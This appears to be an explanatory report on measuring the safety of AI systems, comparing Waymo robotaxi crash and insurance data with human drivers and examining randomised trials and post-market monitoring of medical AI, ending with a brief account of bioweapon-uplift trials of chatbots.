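Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all American operators and found that the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, whereas the two positions are equally common among human drivers.

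Rear-end crashes make up a large share of Waymo's total because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that, per mile, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, and Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often. The 40% figure is evidence against another possible explanation, that robotaxis brake abruptly and other drivers can't stop in time.

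### Serious injuries and deaths

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo had three, which is 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human baseline, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. This calculation treats the baseline as exact, but only a very large error in it could explain the gap between 3 and 58.

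Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes can change after publication. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The figures in Waymo's March and June releases both imply a total of one serious-injury crash in the Phoenix area, so apparently either the Scottsdale crash was not yet in the count or police had classed the injury as less severe. A fourth serious-injury crash would change the interval to between 82% and 98%.

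Two later crashes could also add to the count. In Los Angeles in July, a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In Atlanta in October, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to yield, and two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries, according to The Machine Record. In all three crashes, another vehicle ran into the robotaxi. Waymo's rates measure how often its cars are involved in harmful crashes, regardless of who causes them.

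Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it publishes no separate figure for them. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. Even if no one had died, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the national rate for human drivers in the RAND report. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison doesn't cover.

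Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths, but they depend on how realistic the simulation is. They also cover only crashes that humans had, and robotaxis might cause kinds of fatal crashes that people rarely cause.

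### The IIHS study

IIHS, a research organisation funded by car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues used the same federal reports but sorted them themselves. Operators of highly automated cars had filed 1,692 records for crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped cases in which a person was driving, the car was not on a public road or there was no real crash, which left 736.

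The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the 736 crashes to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. By this standard, 159 crashes (22%) were reportable. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of these, including 64 with no human at the wheel.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 76% based on the exact interval for 64 crashes. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin.

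The sorting involves judgement. The sceptical *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) points out that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. When Jang had a language model apply a similar written test to the federal reports, it classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its cars would still have 61% fewer crashes than human drivers.

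IIHS and Waymo get almost the same result for injuries because both correct for underreporting. Waymo raises the human count to include injuries not reported to police, while IIHS removes robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported. Both studies depend on Waymo's mileage data and its reports to NHTSA, so errors in either source would affect both results.

The IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property, where the robotaxis' advantage is smaller. A robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Its sensors are also expensive, so a minor collision is more likely to cause damage above the reporting threshold. Waymo's own research shows the same pattern. The published version of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes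 but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes over the first 7.1 million miles.

The two studies' results differ most in San Francisco and Austin. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS reports 35% fewer crashes overall. Part of this gap probably comes from IIHS counting minor crashes in dense traffic. Another likely reason is that Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same parts of the city, while IIHS used human crash rates for whole cities. If robotaxis drive mostly where crashes are common, the IIHS method makes them look worse. The gap is even wider in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS reports 4% more crashes overall. Waymo only began limited service there in 2024, so IIHS had few crashes to count. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin with about 11 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 68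 over the same distance.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records or reports to NHTSA. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers. People make these claims when they hold a driver responsible for injuring them or damaging their property, so the claims reflect fault better than crash counts do.

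The first study covered 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo cars and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. A larger study of about 25 million miles gave more precise results, finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall.

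The larger study also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also reports. These percentages imply that people in newer cars had roughly 15% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Having newer cars therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage over drivers in general.

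Unlike the IIHS study, the claims study is not independent, because Waymo took part in the research. Insurers also need to know more than how often people make claims, since a fleet with few claims could still be expensive to insure if each damaged car is expensive to repair. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) wants credible data on the severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

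### Whether the cars have become safer over time

Waymo's injury rate has changed little from one release to the next. It was 0.74 per million miles after 127.2 million miles in September 2025, 0.71 after 170.7 million in December, 0.71 after 220.6 million in March 2026, and 0.67 after 271.3 million in June. But each release includes all the earlier miles, so even a large improvement would show up slowly.

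Subtracting each Waymo release from the next gives the crashes and miles added between them. The counts implied by the September and December figures differ by 28 injury crashes over 43.5 million miles, or 0.64 per million. The next three months, up to the March release, added 34 crashes in 49.9 million miles (0.68 per million), and the three months to June added 27 in 50.7 million (0.53 per million). With so few crashes in each period, the differences between these rates could easily be due to chance.

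Combining the last three periods gives larger numbers and allows a comparison within each city. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles, calculated from Waymo's rounded figures.

| | Waymo, to September 2025 | Waymo, added by June 2026 | Human baseline, to September 2025 | Human baseline, added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
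| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Atlanta | – | 0.81 | – | 6.4 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.62 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Waymo's overall injury rate fell by 16%, even though Los Angeles, where the rate is highest, grew from 20% to 29% of the miles. Applying each city's later rate to the earlier mix of cities gives an overall rate of 0.58, a fall of 22%. That fall could still be due to chance, since the approximate 95% interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 7%.

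The cars may also have moved to safer streets within a city. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco almost halved, but the human baseline there also fell by 29%. Waymo probably expanded into parts of the Bay Area where people crash less, although changes in how it calculates the baseline could have contributed. Across all cities, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than the baseline up to September 2025 and 83% fewer in the miles driven since. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is large and steady, but these figures are not clear evidence that its cars have become safer.

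The rate of airbag crashes has not fallen either. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 airbag crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, or 0.30 per million miles. Waymo's figures imply a rate of about 0.31 in the same two cities since then.

A steady crash rate is still informative. More than half of Waymo's miles date from after September 2025, so the overall result does not depend mainly on old software or a few familiar neighbourhoods. But Waymo combines all its software versions in one record, so a dangerous new version could operate for some time before it noticeably changed the total.

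### Company data, empty cars and the choice of driver

Waymo employees wrote most of the research on Waymo's safety, which is a reason for caution. Outsiders can check much of it, because the company publishes its mileage, its list of crashes and the human data it uses. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem incomplete. Mileage is harder to verify, and IIHS also relied on Waymo's figure. But Waymo would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the human one.

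The descriptions companies write in their crash reports are less reliable than the basic facts. In Jang's data, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model that read the written descriptions classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators describe events, so the recorded contact points are the better source for who hit whom.

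A robotaxi travelling between passengers has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no better. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. In a sample of the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of crashes involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

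As a rough correction based on these figures, if every Waymo had carried someone and injuries were as common as in Jang's crashes with occupied cars, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human baseline. The correction is uncertain because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times of day. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so they offer another check, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle.

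A city that wants to know how much harm each trip causes also needs to count the miles robotaxis drive empty. If half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger, its injury rate per mile with a passenger would be about 1.35, or 64% below the baseline. Robotaxis could increase total injuries if they added enough traffic, but at current injury rates they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

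The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and some critics would prefer to compare robotaxis with careful ones. Waymo replies that its comparison with all drivers measures the effect on current road safety. It also says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. Robotaxis' whole advantage would disappear only if these drivers had an injury rate less than a fifth of the average.

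Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers, because a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have taken an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison in San Francisco, using mileage and crash data for human ride-hail drivers. It had only about 1 million driverless miles from Waymo and about 750,000 from Cruise, another robotaxi company, which is enough to compare minor crashes but not serious injuries. Waymo says there are still no public data on ride-hail drivers that cover the full range of crash outcomes.

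### Freeways and errors that do not cause a crash

Waymo's results apply only to surface streets. The company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and its city results cannot be used to judge freeway safety because the conditions differ. Robotaxis compare especially well with human drivers at intersections and around pedestrians, and freeways have fewer of both. Freeway crashes also happen at higher speeds.

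Differences in speed may affect the city results too. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) that about half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Slower crashes injure fewer people, whoever is driving. Waymo's adjustment for location should remove some of this difference, but it compares areas of a city rather than individual streets.

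Crash rates also leave out dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't end in a collision. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance doesn't affect the injury rate unless there is a collision. Waymo counts crashes in which another car hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not the delay to an ambulance that has to take another route.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such errors can reveal a serious fault even when the crash rate is low. To learn whether robotaxis make them more often than people do, researchers would need to count the same errors by human drivers and know how far those drivers travelled.

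### Operators that publish no mileage

Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other operators, but it could not calculate their crash rates because the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and of these companies only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. IIHS president David Harkey considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

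The crash reports are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "None" as the driver when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Towing is a poor guide to severity because companies often tow a driverless car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes, only the driverless car was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

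Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes that cars have. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. This fits Waymo's results, but it doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often, because the shares would be the same if they had ten times as many crashes of every kind.

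Both the amount and the kind of driving matter when assessing Tesla's safety record. By late July 2026, its cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human driver, according to 快科技. Over that distance, average human drivers in Waymo's cities would be expected to have about 1.4 injury crashes, with a 24% chance of having none. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes, their true rate could still be almost 8 per million miles, twice the rate for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

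Tesla's customers have driven much further with its driver-assistance software, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Crash figures for those cars therefore measure the person and the software together. They can also mislead if people use the software mostly on easy roads. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and drive equally on both, so they average 2.5. If people using the software drive 90% of their miles on freeways and crash at the same rate on each kind of road, they average 1.3. A company could then advertise 48% fewer crashes per mile, although the software had prevented none.

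## Trials and follow-up of AI in medicine

Analysts comparing robotaxis with human drivers have to adjust for streets, cities and the age of the cars, but they can adjust only for differences they know about and have data on. Medical researchers can often avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI.

### What random assignment adds

If hospitals that use AI to read scans miss fewer cancers than hospitals that don't, the software may be the reason, or hospitals that can afford it may also have newer scanners, more experienced radiologists or healthier patients. If researchers instead randomly assign each patient's scan to be read with or without AI, both groups end up with a similar mix of ages, incomes and scanners, and of factors nobody recorded. The groups can still differ by chance, but this matters less as they get larger, and a confidence interval accounts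 for it.

Researchers running a randomized trial still have to choose which outcomes to measure, and the easiest to count, such as the number of suspicious spots found on a scan, may matter little to patients. The result also applies only to the software version, staff and working routine in the trial.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

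The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of giving radiologists AI help and having most mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two.

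Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
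| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

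Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding and treating such a tumour is called *overdiagnosis*. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening.

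### Why 12% fewer interval cancers means "no worse"

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, a ratio of 0.88. The published rates imply 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and the uncertainty in the ratio comes almost entirely from these two small counts. For two counts a and b, the 95% interval runs approximately from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

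With 82 and 93 cases, k is about 1.35, so the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, as published. The true effect of AI could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The researchers designed MASAI as a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The result met this standard because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more. To show that AI was better, the whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12% (80% power), a trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

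"No worse" here means "not more than 20% worse", and the 20% limit is a judgement. Some health services, especially those short of radiologists, might accept that risk in return for a 44% cut in reading work, while others might want a stricter limit.

The statistically significant rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if interval cancers don't fall. If the AI group had had the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

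Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that doctors can now treat earlier, and others may have been overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm also tend to be small and not to have spread. Later screening rounds could help to settle the question, because the number of cancers found in the control group should catch up if AI only brings diagnoses forward.

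The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including invasive cancers (75, against 89 in the control group) and larger or more advanced cancers (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

Sánchez notes that none of the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Few women in a screening programme die of breast cancer within two years, so a trial would need many more women or much longer follow-up to detect a difference in deaths. Screening can save a life only by finding a cancer before it would otherwise have appeared, so interval cancers are a reasonable early sign, though still a precursor of the outcome that matters most.

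### New versions and new hospitals

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version would send more detectable cancers to two radiologists, so it is probably at least as good under MASAI's procedure, but the trial did not screen any women with it.

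Moving software to a new hospital can also change how it behaves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first radiologist to read them. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The mammograms there differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious.

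The sensitivities in the two studies are not comparable. The British researchers followed women for 39 months, so cancers that appeared in the third year also counted as missed. A longer follow-up lowers the measured sensitivity of any reader, human or machine.

### Language models in Nairobi clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that advised clinicians at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the study with OpenAI. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor.

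The tool, AI Consult, sent the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model at several points during a visit. A green mark meant no concern, and a yellow one offered optional advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then ignore the advice. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic. The comparison covered nearly 40,000 visits.

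A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

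The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such random disagreement affects both groups, so it cannot easily create a difference between them. A systematic effect of the notes is more worrying, because clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, and a doctor who sees only the notes may mistake better record-keeping for better care.

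Ratings of the same kind of notes by two OpenAI models showed an even larger effect, with 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because the clinicians had revised their notes in response to a language model, which could make another language model more likely to rate them favorably.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers are also a doubtful measure of good care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

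Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group, and each group had one death. Reviewers found no case of harm caused by the tool's advice. In both fatal cases, the software had produced red alerts that might have helped, but one clinician was in the group without access to the alerts and the other may not have seen them. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

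### The randomised successor

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer documented errors would mean fewer treatment failures. Their trial ran at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers who did not know the assignment phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases.

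Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better with AI.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds were lower. The researchers randomized 103 clinicians rather than the 9,347 patients, which allows much larger chance differences between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. If treatment fails more often at clinics overrepresented in the AI group, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is.

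The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial.

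Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and again rated the notes of clinicians with AI more highly than those of clinicians without it, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. But there was no clear difference in whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how clinicians treated high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition.

Agweyu and colleagues describe AI assistance as safe because reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. They also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. By the rule of three, finding no linked admissions or deaths among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. The Gates Foundation funded the work. OpenAI had no role in the trial, but it gave Penda computing credits to develop the tool. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

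### When reviewers see only the notes

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined each patient separately and provided the treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

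The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback, and most said it was helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were mixed. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for infections and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of these cases they would have detected.

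This casts doubt on how much the error reductions in Nairobi benefited patients, since those ratings also came from doctors who saw only notes. But the Nigerian health workers had less medical training than Kenya's clinical officers and were seeing patients they would often have referred to a doctor. The Nigerian study also could not measure whether AI improved anyone's health, because the health workers' plans were never used for treatment.

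The health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Having a human make the final decision is a weak safeguard if that person cannot tell good advice from bad.

More expert users may have the opposite problem and ignore good advice, so accurate software does not necessarily make its users more accurate. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

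Long use of AI may also weaken doctors' own skills, an effect that a short trial would miss. In one study that Sánchez reviews, after doctors began routinely using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared doctors before and after they started using AI, so something else may also have changed.

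### Adverse-event reports and recalls

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Once a device is on sale, manufacturers and hospitals report suspected harm and malfunctions to an FDA database called MAUDE. The paper questions how well a system built for ordinary devices captures AI faults. A broken pump is easy to notice, but when software misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too and have nothing to report.

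*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites a study of 266 reports on devices with machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm and 4% near misses. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so their small share suggests most go unreported. The review found no estimate of AI-related harm with a proper denominator in the literature.

Recalls can at least be measured against a known number of devices. The review cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) used a slightly different list and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%), according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of these recalls came within a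 year of authorisation.

Many recalls have little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, for reasons that included short battery life and a faulty locking mechanism. Three quarters involved software, but this category includes missing scans, which can happen with any program. In the 2026 study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device. The study's totals imply that they had recalled about 2% of the rest.

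The same study found that 7.8% of devices without clinical performance studies were recalled, which implies a rate of 3.8% for the others. Poor testing before release may well lead to more faults afterwards. But devices were not assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may also differ in other ways, such as the share with physical parts.

None of these studies can measure how often patients are harmed, because the FDA's records do not show how much each device is used. In the benefit-risk study, manufacturers had recalled 39% of devices with adverse-event reports and 4% of those without. Dangerous devices would produce this pattern, but so would widely used ones, because a device in a thousand hospitals has more chances to be both reported and recalled. Manufacturers that search harder for faults will also recall more products.

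### An outside check of a sepsis model

Checking a system's output against patients' records can reveal failures that nobody reports. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes at their own hospital.

The Michigan team measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63, which Sánchez also cites. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital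 patients.

Epic has since revised the model, so these figures provide little evidence of its present quality. The study is still a good example of a check that doesn't depend on accident reports. The researchers had a complete list of patients, including those for whom the model had raised no alert, so they could count the cases it missed.

### Outputs, decisions and patients

Santoro's three possible denominators in health care (the output, the decision and the patient visit) can give very different rates for the same system. One example is an earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda's clinicians used in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 of its replies. The doctors judged 115 to contain potentially harmful advice, and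 clinicians had adopted at least part of that advice in 67 cases. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice per output | 115 / 1,469 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice adopted per assisted decision | 67 / 1,469 | 4.6% |
| Harmful advice adopted per patient visit, with or without AI | 4.6% × 36,670 / 78,366 | about 2.1% |
| Known patient harm per assisted visit | 0 / 1,469 | 0%, with an upper bound of 0.2% |

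The third rate is reliable only if the reviewed replies were typical of all uses of the tool, and the last only if follow-up would have found the harm.

A developer comparing two models would want the rate per output, because clinicians' habits don't affect it. A clinic deciding whether to keep the tool needs the rate per assisted decision, which also reflects how well staff catch the tool's mistakes. A health ministry concerned with total harm needs the rate per patient visit, which rises as more clinicians use the tool even if its advice stays the same.

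The rate per output can also fall without any gain in safety. The earlier version of AI Consult replied only when a clinician clicked a button. The version in the 2025 study ran automatically and produced about 155,000 replies over about 20,600 visits, or 7.5 per visit. If both versions gave harmful advice in 8% of visits, with only one harmful reply in each of those visits, the newer version's rate per output would be about 1%.

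All of these rates also need to be compared with care without AI. The reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' original notes. The tool's advice helped reduce the risk in 118 cases, more than the 67 in which clinicians adopted harmful advice, but the net effect on patients depends on how severe each error was.

### Randomised trials of misuse

Researchers can also use random assignment to test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. One common worry is that a chatbot could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Researchers cannot measure attacks, so they give people safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skills. One group can use a chatbot and the internet, and the other only the internet. The difference in success between the groups is called *uplift*.

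OpenAI published an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students in January 2024. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic had small groups of people write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with its Claude Opus 4 model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk.

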